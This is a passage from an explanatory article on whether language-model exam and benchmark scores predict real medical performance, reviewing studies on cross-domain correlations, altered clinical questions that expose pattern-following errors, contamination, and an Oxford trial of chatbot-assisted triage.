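The last result is not statistically significant, so it doesn't show that models with higher exam scores write worse summaries, but it gives no reason to expect better ones either. Someone who used exam scores to choose between two models would pick the safer one about three times in four, but the scores would be little help in choosing a model to summarise notes.

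### Why scores rise together

Commonsense and medical scores can correlate across models even if neither ability depends on the other, because bigger models with more training do better at nearly everything. For illustration, suppose model size correlates at 0.9 with each score and nothing else connects the two. The scores will then correlate at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 across all models, but at zero among models of the same size.

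Ruan and colleagues found that within most families of models, such as the small, medium and large versions of Llama 2, the general factor rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute, the amount of calculation used in training. Compute explains over 90% of the variation within a family, though families differ in how much ability they get from the same compute. The relation was regular enough for them to predict how well GPT-4 would carry out multi-step tasks, using simpler benchmarks and data only from weaker models. Predictions across domains can therefore work well, provided the models differ a lot in scale.

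Models' scores in different domains are still correlated on average after accounting for model size, but less strongly. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, compared the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 groups of puzzles from BIG-Bench Hard, from logic problems to spotting sarcasm. The average rank correlation between groups was 0.64. Kearns then predicted each score from the model's number of parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training) and correlated the differences between the actual and predicted scores. The average correlation fell to 0.48, and a few pairs of groups became slightly negatively correlated.

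Model size explains part of the correlation but leaves a good deal unexplained. Some of the rest may reflect a real shared ability, and some probably comes from training data, which parameter counts don't capture, and from similarities among related models, since the leaderboard that supplied the scores covers thousands of models but only 64 architectures.

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability that its users take it to measure. Kearns argues that the general factor lacks it because the factor is largely a stand-in for model size. In a standard analysis, one factor explained 72% of the variance that the puzzle groups share. In Kearns's preferred statistical model, which includes size and lets scores follow an S-shaped curve as ability grows, the largest factor explained 41%. But it also explained 41% in a version that kept the curve and left out size. The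 drop therefore seems to come from the curve, so the case that the factor merely measures size is weaker than the thesis suggests.

A wide range of release dates also raises the correlation between benchmarks. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, with 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, such as maths and coding. It warns that a benchmark covering models from 2019 to 2025 will correlate highly with almost any other, because models released that far apart rank in the same order on nearly every benchmark.

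A user choosing between current models doesn't have that range to work with. Freyer and colleagues reported MedQA scores for GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash that differ by one question in 1,273. Krakauer also finds that the general factor weakens in newer models. On four benchmarks, its share was 92% among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, and 64% among four released from September 2024 onwards. He reads this as a sign of growing specialisation but notes that four models are too few to confirm it. A simpler possible explanation is that when models are close together and near the top of the scale, chance accounts for more of the remaining differences, so correlations fall even if the models' abilities haven't changed.

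### What one failure says about one model

The second question concerns one model that has given one wrong answer. As an invented example, suppose half of all models are unreliable in medicine, and that 95% of the unreliable models and 85% of the reliable ones fail a certain everyday question. The results for 200 models would be:

| | Fail the question | Pass the question |
|---|---|---|
| 100 unreliable models | 95 | 5 |
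| 100 reliable models | 85 | 15 |
| All 200 | 180 | 20 |

Of the 200 models, 180 fail, and 95 of those are unreliable. Seeing a model fail therefore raises the probability that it is unreliable only from 50% to 95/180, or about 53%. A pass is more informative because it lowers the probability to 5/20, or 25%, but only one model in ten passes.

By Bayes' rule, a failure multiplies the odds that a model is unreliable by the ratio between the two failure rates, which here is 95/85, or about 1.12. If 60% of unreliable models and 10% of reliable ones failed, the ratio would be 6, and a failure would raise the probability of unreliability to 86%. An error that nearly every model makes can't have a high ratio. Most of the models that Wunderlich tested in February 2026 got the car wash question wrong, so a failure at that time was weak evidence of how one model compared with the others.

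Asking more questions helps only if they are different enough for the failures to be independent. Ten independent failures, each with the ratio of 1.12, would raise the probability of unreliability from 50% to about 75%. Failing ten versions of the car wash question wouldn't raise it as much, because a model that fails one will probably fail the rest for the same reason.

Li and colleagues' July 2026 test separated models much better, which makes a high ratio possible. But the ratio is high only if the models that fail the test are also the ones that are unreliable in medicine, and nobody seems to have checked whether they are.

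*Item response theory*, the statistical method behind many human exams, describes the same problem for any test question. Luo and colleagues use a version in which the probability of a correct answer is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is the question's *discrimination*, or how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals b has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Suppose a = 1 and a second model is one unit more able than the first. If the question's difficulty matches the first model's ability, the first has a 50% chance and the second has a 73% chance. If the question is three units harder than that, the chances fall to 5% and 12%, so both models will usually fail and the result hardly distinguishes them.

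Suppose, again with invented numbers, that reliable models are right in 95% of patients' cases and unreliable ones in 80%. Failing the everyday question is some evidence that the model is unreliable, but it lowers the chance that the model gets the next patient's case right only from 87.5% to 87.1%.

This calculation assumes that the model's answer to the everyday question is evidence only of its overall reliability. If the case contains the same kind of trap, a failure on the everyday question could be much stronger evidence that the model will fail on the case too.

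The strong correlations across models don't contradict any of this, because they are correlations between averages over many questions. A single answer is mostly noise. Ilić and Gignac report an internal consistency of 0.72 for a test of 29 school mathematics questions, where 1 would mean that the scores contain no random error. The standard formula for shortening a test of k questions with internal consistency α to a single question is

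α / (k − (k − 1)α),

which gives about 0.08. If one maths question says so little about ability in maths, it will usually say less about ability in medicine.

Even within medicine, questions on the same topic often don't measure the same ability. Before fitting their model, Luo and colleagues checked whether the 100 questions in each of 11 topics reflected a single ability, and discarded those that had little in common with the rest. They kept 645 of the 1,100 questions, including only 31 of the 100 on communication skills. Some of the discarded questions may have been so easy or so hard that nearly all models gave the same result. Still, a model's correct answer to one cardiology question is weaker evidence about how it will do on the next than their shared topic suggests.

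How hard a question is for people is also a poor predictor of how hard it is for a model. *Do Large Language Models have Shared Weaknesses in Medical Question Answering?* (2023) tested 16 models on 874 questions from Polish medical licensing exams. The correlation between how well models and people did on each question was only 0.09 to 0.13. The models tested are old and newer ones may differ, but a doctor's sense of which questions were easy would have barely helped predict which ones these models answered correctly.

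### Whether training in one domain carries over

Epoch AI describes two explanations for why a single dimension captures so much of the variation in benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and improve together only because customers want all of them and developers work on all of them. Benchmark tables would look roughly the same in both worlds. The difference matters for medicine because a hospital in the deep world could expect progress in mathematics to improve diagnosis, while in the contingent world developers would have to train models for diagnosis.

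The second component of Epoch AI's analysis offers some evidence for the contingent view. Models that score high on it are good at carrying out tasks with software but relatively weak at vision and advanced maths. It is called "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all Claude models. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has concentrated on coding, and this did not by itself make the models exceptional at maths. The component is only borderline significant, and Epoch AI doesn't consider it strong evidence.

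Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, and its *Domain-specific ECI* gives separate scores for individual fields. A model with 160 in maths and 155 overall does as well in maths as a typical model with an overall score of 160. According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), most generations of Claude have scored above their overall level in software engineering and below it in maths. By May 2026 the maths gap had nearly closed, with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both within a point of their overall scores. These scores compare Claude with other models, so the gap doesn't mean that Claude is bad at maths.

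Among Krakauer's four newest models, a second factor seems to separate tests that require long chains of reasoning, such as hard mathematics, from tests that require wide recall. With only four models, this could easily be chance. A doctor needs both abilities, and if the factor is real, training a model in mathematical reasoning improves them unequally.

Researchers have tested the effect of medical training more directly, because developers of medical models usually start from a general model that anyone can evaluate alongside the medical one. The table shows five pairs from Kweon and colleagues, each made up of a model and the same model after extra training. The first four models had extra medical training in English, and the last had extra training in Korean with no medical focus.

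| General model → further-trained model | US exam (MedQA) | Korean exams |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B → Meditron3-70B | 79.4 → 79.7 | 74.3 → 73.5 |
| Llama 3 70B → Meerkat-70B | 75.9 → 77.9 | 72.1 → 72.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B → Meditron3-8B | 63.3 → 62.0 | 50.9 → 49.4 |
| Llama 3 8B → Meerkat-8B | 62.4 → 62.5 | 47.2 → 46.5 |
| SOLAR 10.7B → EEVE 10.8B | 54.5 → 53.5 | 48.9 → 54.9 |

Most of these changes are too small to mean much individually, but none of the four medical models improved on the Korean exams. The Korean-language model gained six points on them without any medical training. Training helped when it supplied what the model lacked, which was Korean more than medical knowledge.

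Ren and colleagues found something similar with a different kind of test, their MR-Bench, which includes choosing procedures and filling in missing medications. Several small medical models, among them MedGemma-4B, did much better on exams like MedQA than the general models they were built from, but worse on MR-Bench. Qwen3-8B, a general model, had the best MR-Bench average among open models under 10 billion parameters, at 43.6%. GPT-5, a far larger general model, reached 64.1%. Training on exam-style material can evidently raise exam scores while making a model worse at other medical work.

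A more recent result is much more favourable to medical training. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) compares a medical model with Gemma-4-31B, the general model it started from, on the difficult part of HealthBench, a set of health conversations that graders mark against written criteria. The score for seeking missing context rose from 22.9 to 47.3, and the score for referring emergencies rose from 31.6 to 53.3. Scores on all seven themes rose by more than eight points.

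In the report's tests outside medicine, the model lost between one and three points on following instructions and using software tools, and gained 3.2 points on graduate-level science and less than one on mathematics. When the developers applied medical training to another model, Qwen3.8-27B, it improved on all six general tests, and its science score rose from 81.3 to 89.7. In these cases, medical training improved performance in related subjects and did little damage in distant ones.

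The developers reported these figures themselves, and criteria that reward particular habits, such as asking for missing details, may favour a model trained in those habits. Still, the gains are too large to dismiss. Whether medical training beats the general model depends on the training and the test. A hospital can't tell from a label such as "medical model", so it should compare the specialised model with the general model it was built from on the tasks it plans to use it for.

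### Predicting success from what a task demands

Domains like "medicine" and "everyday life" may be too broad to predict from. Answering a medical exam question and answering a worried parent's phone call are both medicine, but they make different demands. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) instead proposes rating tasks by their demands, and introduces ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), a collection of questions rated this way.

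Each question gets a rating on each of 18 scales, which cover the kinds of thinking and knowledge a fully competent solver would need. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) explains that 0 means a negligible demand, while 5+ means a demand beyond the highest level in the written rating guide. The collection has 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, for a total of almost 290,000 ratings. Researchers can use these shared scales to compare a medical question with a legal or an everyday one.

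One can profile a model by plotting how often it succeeds at each level of a demand. Its success rate should fall along an S-shaped curve as the demand rises, as in item response theory, and the level where it succeeds half the time is a natural measure of its ability on that scale. Item response theory estimates a question's difficulty from other models' results, so the estimates depend on which models were tested, whereas demand ratings are based on the question itself and stay the same as models improve.

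One can predict the result on a new question by rating its demands and giving the ratings to an *assessor*, a separate program that has learned from earlier successes and failures which combinations of demands lead to errors. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* reports that this method predicts results well on unseen questions, including those from new tasks and benchmarks. If that holds in medicine, the method would be considerably better than guessing from an exam score. The ratings might show, for example, that the exam requires a lot of knowledge, while the telephone call requires less knowledge but more skill in working out what the caller has left out.

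Luo and colleagues used item response theory to predict language models' individual answers on medical exams. They estimated the properties of the questions from 57 models. For each remaining model, they estimated its ability from its answers to about 500 questions (80% of the total) and predicted its answers to the rest. The predictions were right 83.3% of the time, even though they drew on many answers from the same exams and some were easy because nearly all models get certain questions right.

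Any method that predicts performance from a task's demands will probably miss some failures. GPT-4 solved Nezhurina and colleagues' puzzle about Alice's brother with some small numbers but not with others. The demands were the same each time, so demand ratings would have predicted the same result each time. The car wash question would probably get low ratings on most scales because it demands so little of a competent solver, and an assessor that had seen no similar failures would have predicted that most models would get it right.

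## Whether the same kind of error appears in medical questions

A model's failure on the car wash question is most informative about medical cases where a familiar pattern could also outweigh the fact that should decide the answer. Medicine has many familiar patterns, and doctors are usually right to follow them, but doing so is dangerous when one detail about a patient makes the usual answer wrong.

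Psychologists call this kind of mistake the *Einstellung effect*, in which a method that has worked before comes to mind so readily that people miss a better one. Several research groups have written or altered medical questions to see whether language models make the same mistake.

### A patient with no brain

Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, wrote mARC-QA, a set of 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. One question is about a lethargic patient who has no brain, takes an anticoagulant (a drug that slows blood clotting) and has an abnormal EEG (a recording of the brain's electrical activity). The patient cannot have bleeding in the brain, even though medical texts often link it with anticoagulants, and the lethargy and abnormal EEG seem to fit.

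That changes how to read everything else. There can be no bleed in a brain that isn't there. A normal EEG is impossible too, so the abnormal one isn't a sign of new illness. The lethargy remains, but the question doesn't give its duration, and a patient who has always been lethargic may not need treatment for it. The right choice is therefore to ask for more of the patient's history first. GPT-4o instead took the abnormal EEG as a sign of possible bleeding inside the skull. (Such bleeding can also occur outside the brain, so the answer is less absurd than it sounds, but the EEG is no evidence for it.)

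The anticoagulant has the same role in the medical question as the short distance has in the car wash question. But the deciding fact isn't hidden in the medical question, so the model only has to work out what follows from it. In this respect the medical question is easier.

Other items put a test result just past the usual cut-off for treatment, in a patient to whom that cut-off doesn't apply. About half include seeking more information as an option. In an item about measuring blood pressure in an amputated limb, OpenAI's o1 followed the usual routine of rechecking the reading and claimed that blood pressure can be measured on the forehead with special cuffs, which don't exist.

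Five doctors averaged 66% on the test. The best models were DeepSeek-R1 at 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 50%, and o1 at 48%, each averaged over 15 runs. These models date from around the end of 2024, and all do far better on ordinary medical exams.

The doctors scored 66%, so people fall for the traps too. At least three of the five doctors were wrong on 20 of the 100 questions, and on those 20 DeepSeek-R1 scored 51% and the doctors 36%. Kim and colleagues argue that these questions weren't ambiguous, because ambiguity would make a model's answers vary, whereas DeepSeek-R1 was consistently right on nine of the 20 and consistently wrong on eight. But a mistake in the answer key would also make a good model look consistently wrong. Kim and colleagues inspected those eight questions and found no systematic flaw, though an outside check would be more reassuring. They also acknowledge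 that patients like these are very rare, so the scores don't show how often models make such errors in ordinary cases.

Soffer, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of large language models in medical ethics reasoning*, tested seven models on medical-ethics dilemmas and lateral-thinking puzzles, asking each model every question ten times. Soffer describes the method as making "simple tweaks to familiar cases" in a press release from Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group. The researchers report, in an extract on the news site Mind Matters (2025), that the models often gave the answer people expect to the familiar version, even where the changes made it inappropriate. They present these questions as illustrations, so the paper is better evidence that the error occurs in medical ethics than of how common it is.

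### Changing the diagnosis

A model may also fail an unusual question because it lacks the medical knowledge. Paired cases, like the everyday pairs with a couch and a lamp, help to tell missing knowledge from a failure to use a detail. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built 5,383 pairs covering 49 diseases for *MedEinst*. From an existing dataset, they chose cases in which two diseases were almost equally likely, and had a language model rewrite each as a patient's own account. Then they replaced the features that distinguish the first disease with features that point to the second, and left the rest unchanged. A model that gives the first diagnosis both times has kept its answer despite the new evidence.

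The researchers' main measure, the *bias trap rate*, is

(pairs where the model gives the first diagnosis both times) / (pairs where it got the original case right).

They also report how often each model got both versions right, so we can calculate how often it switched to some third, wrong diagnosis. The last three columns of the table are percentages of the cases that the model had diagnosed correctly before the change.

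| Model | Original case right | Then right on the changed case | Kept the old diagnosis | Gave a third diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 29% | 52% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 20% | 61% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 29% | 43% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42% | 27% | 46% | 27% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B (a medical model) | 45% | 16% | 66% | 18% |

When the cases were changed, GPT-5 kept the old diagnosis in about half of those it had originally solved. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so less often, but it more often switched to another wrong diagnosis, so the two models were right on the changed cases about equally often. Chen and colleagues argue that stronger models are more prone to the trap because they have learned the common patterns better. The trap rates partly support this, but since accuracy was similar, GPT-5, the stronger model, doesn't seem to have been worse overall at using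 the new evidence.

In more than 35% of its errors, GPT-5 ignored the deciding symptoms completely, though it probably could have recognised their meaning in many of these cases. Chen and colleagues also used GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 to judge the pairs, and kept a pair only if at least two of the three agreed that the changed case pointed to the second disease. So as judges, these models mostly approved diagnoses that they mostly missed when they had to make them. Checking a diagnosis is easier than finding one, but the result resembles what Wu and colleagues found with impossible everyday requests, where models often recognised the problem when asked about it separately.

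The cases are unusually hard. Even the best ordinary model got only about half of the originals right, and when two diseases are so similar, keeping the first diagnosis may sometimes be a reasonable mistake. Four doctors approved 96.1% of a sample of 1,500 pairs, but the paper reports no scores for doctors taking the test, so it is unclear how much better a person would do.

Chen and colleagues also built a system that makes a model look for evidence for and against each candidate diagnosis. With Qwen3-32B, it raised accuracy on the original cases from 40% to 69%. But among the cases the model solved in their original form, the share it also solved after they were altered rose only from 29% to 35%. The system had already learned from training cases in the same dataset, so even this gain may not carry over to other patients.

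### Answers that depend on the options

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from MedQA and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them. Since the medical problem hadn't changed, a model that works out the answer should rule out the remaining options and choose the new one.

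All six models did worse. In tests from March and April 2025, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 92.7% to 83.8%, o3-mini's from 95.6% to 79.4%, and Llama-3.3-70B's from 80.9% to 42.7%. These figures are rough because there were only 68 questions. DeepSeek-R1's drop amounts to six questions, with a confidence interval of about 3 to 19 percentage points.

This error differs somewhat from the everyday one, because no detail about the patient should have changed the model's conclusion. It is closer to Nananukul and Kejriwal's finding that models score much lower when they have to answer without options. The test had no human comparison group, and people may also be reluctant to choose "none". Still, the fall from 81% to 43% makes it unlikely that Llama-3.3-70B was solving most of these problems independently of the options.

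### Questions the model has seen before

Another possible explanation is *contamination*, which means that test questions, and often their answers, were in the model's training data. A model that memorized "reassurance" as the answer to a particular question will do worse when that option is removed, but so will a model that was not trained on the question and learned that such symptoms usually go with reassurance. Bedi and colleagues' test can't distinguish these two cases.

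A simple calculation gives some idea of how much contamination could matter. Suppose a model has memorised a share m of the questions and always gets them right, and that it gets a share a of the others right. Its score is then

m + (1 − m)a.

GPT-6.1 Sol scored 96.86% on MedQA. Suppose it had memorised a quarter of the questions, about the share that the best models could reconstruct in Nananukul and Kejriwal's test, and answered all of those correctly. Its accuracy on the rest would then be (0.9686 − 0.25)/0.75, or 95.8%. If the memorised questions were no harder than the rest, memory would have added only about one point to its score. At the extreme, if the model would have failed every memorised question without memory, its score would have been about 72%. Nananukul and Kejriwal found a modest drop in accuracy on questions that models couldn't reproduce, which suggests that the score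 without memory would be much nearer 95.8% than 72%.

A more direct approach is to use new questions. Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LiveMedBench*, collect cases every week from four online medical communities, where verified doctors have already replied. They compared each model's score on the full set with its score on cases from after its training data ended. Of the 38 models, 32 did worse on the later cases, but the largest drop was 3.99 percentage points. Some of the decline may come from changes in medical practice or from the later cases being harder. But a forum post is probably less likely than a famous exam question to appear many times in training data, so having seen the questions in training could have raised MedQA scores more. Prem, Kuppa and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, propose a benchmark that researchers can regenerate, which should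 also make old answers less useful.

Contamination can inflate exam scores and so widen the gap between an exam and a new test. It explains much less convincingly why, in Chen and colleagues' paired cases, a model solves a newly written case and then gives the same diagnosis after the evidence has changed.

### Ignoring the patient's circumstances

The altered questions are artificial, so it matters whether similar errors occur in questions that nobody designed as traps. LiveMedBench has 2,756 real cases from 38 specialties. For each one, Yan and colleagues turned the doctor's reply into a list of about six criteria, and GPT-4.1 marked the models' answers against them. GPT-5.2 scored highest, with 39.2%. An answer also loses points for leaving out things the doctor included, so this score isn't the percentage of its advice that was right. The marking is also imperfect, since GPT-4.1's scores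 on 50 cases had a correlation of 0.54 with those of two doctors.

Yan and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 describe what went wrong in each of six models' 100 lowest-scoring cases, and they grouped the descriptions into types. The table gives the percentages for four of these types.

| Model | Neglected the patient's context | Applied a guideline too broadly or rigidly | Lacked or had outdated knowledge | Invented something or wrongly blocked a reply |
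|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 35 | 28 | 8 | 0 |
| GLM-4.5 | 40 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| Baichuan M3 | 41 | 29 | 7 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 | 43 | 23 | 11 | 6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45 | 32 | 11 | 6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 48 | 28 | 17 | 4 |

Neglect of context was the most common problem for every model. The paper says that missing knowledge and invention each account for about 0 to 8% of errors in leading models, which fits the first three rows but not Grok 4.1 or GPT-OSS-120B. The percentages for GPT-OSS-120B and for Qwen3-14B each add up to more than 100 across all error types, so some cases apparently have more than one label.

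GPT-4.1's instructions include an example of neglected context, in which a model recognises the disease but overlooks that the patient is pregnant and shouldn't have the treatment. This error has the same form as the everyday ones, since the usual treatment is the familiar pattern and the pregnancy is the detail that should override it. But the category also covers bland, general replies in which no familiar pattern seems to have misled the model. The example may have made GPT-4.1 more likely to apply the label, and the paper doesn't report any check of the labels by doctors.

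A separate experiment offers some support for the labels. Yan and colleagues let the models look up medical literature for new cases from January 2026. Qwen3-14B improved from 8.7% to 15.5%, but GPT-5.2 improved only from 36.8% to 37.2%. If GPT-5.2's main problem had been missing facts, looking them up should have helped more, unless the search failed to find the right ones. In their introduction, Yan and colleagues conclude from this experiment that the failures come from gaps in knowledge, not poor reasoning. That may be true of Qwen3-14B, but it doesn't fit GPT-5.2's results or the paper's own error analysis.

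*The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from four kinds of clinical inference task, on which models repeatedly failed even when they had the relevant knowledge. It attributes the failures to the models' architecture and says that making the models larger won't be enough. The failures alone can't establish that architecture is the cause, because different training might fix them in the same architecture.

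### Whether models fail on the same cases

If the worst cases were the same for every model, a hospital could learn a new model's weak spots from an old one's. Yan and colleagues measured the overlap with the *Jaccard index*, the number of items that two sets share divided by the number of different items in the two sets together. If two lists of 100 cases have k cases in common, they contain 200 − k different cases, so

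J = k / (200 − k).

The mean overlap across pairs of models was 0.24, which corresponds to about 39 shared cases among their worst 100. Two unrelated lists would share only about four (100 × 100 / 2,756). A case on one model's list therefore has roughly a 39% chance of being on another's, compared with less than 4% for a case chosen at random. Yan and colleagues nevertheless call the overlap low and conclude that each model has weaknesses of its own. One model's failures help predict where another will fail, but they miss most of its weak spots, so a hospital that switches models has to look for weak spots again.

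### When some errors are much worse than others

Overlooking a pregnancy can do far more harm than forgetting to suggest a follow-up appointment. LiveMedBench therefore gives each criterion a weight from −10 to 10, with the extremes for details that could lead to a death. A case's score is the sum of the weights of the criteria that apply to the answer, divided by the sum of all the positive weights. Negative scores count as 0.

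For example, suppose a case has three desirable items worth 10, 6 and 4 points, and a 10-point penalty for recommending a drug that the patient must not take. An answer with the first two items scores 16/20, or 80%. If it also recommends the drug, it scores 6/20, or 30%. An answer that includes only the 4-point item and recommends the drug gets −6/20, which counts as 0. An answer with nothing useful and nothing harmful also gets 0.

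The weights penalize dangerous advice up to a point, but the average score doesn't show whether a model's bad answers were useless or dangerous. This matters for the threshold at which the system is worth using, because a useless answer is close to not using the system at all, while a dangerous one may do many times more harm than a correct answer does good. Yan and colleagues report safety separately. GPT-5.2 failed 38.2% of the safety criteria and Qwen3-14B failed 52.9%, though these failures include missing warnings as well as harmful recommendations.

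### The same patient in different words

Models can also change their answer when nothing relevant has changed, as they did with the puzzle about Alice's brother. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 open models for this, using 200 medical questions, half of them from MedQA, and ten generated rewordings of each.

It is hard to ensure that a rewording keeps the original meaning. Common measures of similarity may rate "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" as similar because the sentences share most of their words. Alkaeed and colleagues therefore used a program that checks whether one text follows from another, and kept a rewording only if the original and the rewording each followed from the other. They then refined the selection with a language model, and a clinical expert audited it.

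Models with medical training were not consistently steadier than general models of the same family and size, and the steadiest models included some of both kinds. Changes in a model's confidence were only weakly related to changes in its answers, so a user can't take steady confidence as a sign that the model would give the same answer if the question were worded differently. Alkaeed and colleagues cite earlier work by Hager and colleagues that found a larger effect in versions of Llama 2, which are now very old. In that work, phrasing alone changed performance by 8 to 50%, and the order of the information changed it by 5 to 18%.

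There is also evidence that models react too strongly to new details. In a *script concordance test*, the examinee reads a case, then rates how much a new piece of information raises or lowers the likelihood of a diagnosis, on a scale from −2 to +2. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) summarises a 2025 publication by McCoy and colleagues, in which even models built for reasoning scored much lower on this test than on multiple-choice exams. They chose −2 and +2 too often and the neutral rating too rarely.

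### Do newer reasoning models close the gap?

Bedi and colleagues' results support the argument that models which reason at length before answering already make fewer of these errors. The two reasoning models in their test, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost less than half as much accuracy as Llama-3.3-70B when the right option was removed. On LiveMedBench, scores for successive OpenAI models rose from 5.1% for GPT-4o to 13.8% for GPT-4.1 and 39.2% for GPT-5.2, although reasoning was not the only thing that changed between them. Google's models improved much less, from 16.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 18.3% for Gemini 3 Pro.

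Results on the altered cases are less encouraging. On mARC-QA, DeepSeek-R1 scored only two points higher than DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason at length by default. When GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 solved the original case in one of Chen and colleagues' pairs, they found the new diagnosis in the altered case fewer than three times in ten. Reasoning seems to help more when the model has to reject a set of options than when it has to notice that one fact has changed the diagnosis, but differences in difficulty between the tests could also explain these results.

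The newest models Chen and colleagues tested are from autumn 2025, about a year older than those that now score above 95% on MedQA. Some newer models no longer make errors like the car wash one, so the medical equivalents may have become rarer too, but someone would have to run the paired cases on current models to find out.

### Similar errors and a shared cause

The medical and everyday errors have a similar form, so a common cause is plausible. A model trained to predict text will learn that anticoagulants go with bleeding and that short distances go with walking, and in both cases it may give the pattern too much weight. But all these medical studies examine models' answers, not the computation behind them, and different faults can lead to the same wrong answer.

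A single fault doesn't explain all of the evidence well. In Chen and colleagues' pairs, the models' answers changed too little when the evidence changed, but in the script concordance tests they changed too much. A general tendency to follow familiar patterns might explain both results if medical texts mostly discuss findings that matter a great deal, but an explanation that fits opposite results is hard to test.

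DeepSeek R1, one of the few models in both sets of paired tests, was among the best at the everyday pairs but did poorly on the medical ones, so a model can do well on everyday traps and still fall for medical ones. This doesn't rule out a common cause for the errors in both sets, because the medical pairs also require a lot of knowledge and involve very similar diagnoses.

Researchers could get better evidence by giving both kinds of test to the same models and checking whether those that get more everyday trick questions wrong also get more medical ones wrong, after allowing for general ability. Soffer and colleagues came closest by giving lateral-thinking puzzles and medical dilemmas to the same seven models. But with seven models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 to be statistically significant, and a few illustrative questions are too few to measure either tendency well. A further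 experiment could train a model on everyday pairs until it stops ignoring the deciding fact, and then test it on medical pairs. If it also made fewer medical errors, without any new medical knowledge, a shared cause would be much more likely.

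## From answering a written case to helping a patient

In nearly all the medical tests described so far, the model was given a written case, and whoever writes a case has already done much of a doctor's work. Sivanathan and colleagues describe a 41-year-old woman who tells a triage tool that she has had a headache since the day before. She doesn't mention that the pain peaked within seconds, that it was the worst of her life, or that it began as she lifted a suitcase. These details point to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). The tool doesn't ask about them, so it suggests a tension headache or migraine and assigns her to routine follow-up.

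Someone writing an exam question about the same woman would mention the sudden onset, knowing that it matters, and leave out most of what she might say about her sleep or her job. The writer would also ask for something definite, such as the most likely diagnosis, when the woman may only want to know whether she can take another painkiller. The candidate could be sure that one of the options was right, whereas a real patient may have two illnesses or none, or may not have said enough for anyone to tell.

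When a patient has not said enough, the right response is to ask for more or to refer them. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a March 2026 preprint by Auger and Scott, who ran 1,000 simulated headache consultations and varied how much of the history the models received. Given complete histories, the models were right 97.5% of the time. Given 20% of the information, they recognised that they could not yet decide in only 13.8% of cases, up from 5.2%, and their lists of possible diagnoses did not get longer.

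### The steps between a symptom and an action

For advice to help, the patient has to tell the model about the problem, the model has to ask for what is missing and give a good answer, and the patient has to retain the important part and act on it. If p₁ to p₅ are the probabilities that each step goes right, given that the earlier ones did, the chance of success is

p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅.

If five steps each go right 90% of the time, the chance that all five go right is only 59%. A licensing exam mostly measures p₃, the chance that the model's answer is good. The formula is a simplification, because the model can make up for a patient's poor first message by asking a good question, and a worried patient may go to hospital despite bad advice. But it shows how a model that gives excellent answers can still be of little use to patients.

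### The Oxford trial

The most direct evidence on these steps comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues, led from the University of Oxford and published in February 2026. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions ranging from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, revising each until they agreed on the right level of care, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, then listed the conditions worth considering for each scenario.

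The 1,298 participants were adults living in the UK. Each read up to two scenarios as if they were the patient, chose a level of care, and named the conditions behind that choice. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (a model that searches the internet before it answers), or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group produced 600 responses. The researchers counted the conditions in a response as correct if at least one was on the doctors' lists.

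The researchers also gave each scenario directly to the models. The table compares those results with how often the models mentioned a relevant condition when talking to participants.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone | Mentioned one in conversation | Chose the right level of care, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

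The participants' own final answers were much worse. In every chatbot group, participants named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of responses and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which implies that the control group named one at most about 48% of the time. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the right level of care. Across all groups, 43% of these choices were right, compared with 20% for random guessing.

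The chatbots didn't help people choose the right care, and people who used them were worse at naming what might be wrong. Poor communication isn't the only problem, because even when given the whole scenario, the models chose the right level of care only 56.3% of the time on average, although they almost always named a relevant condition.

### Where the right answer got lost

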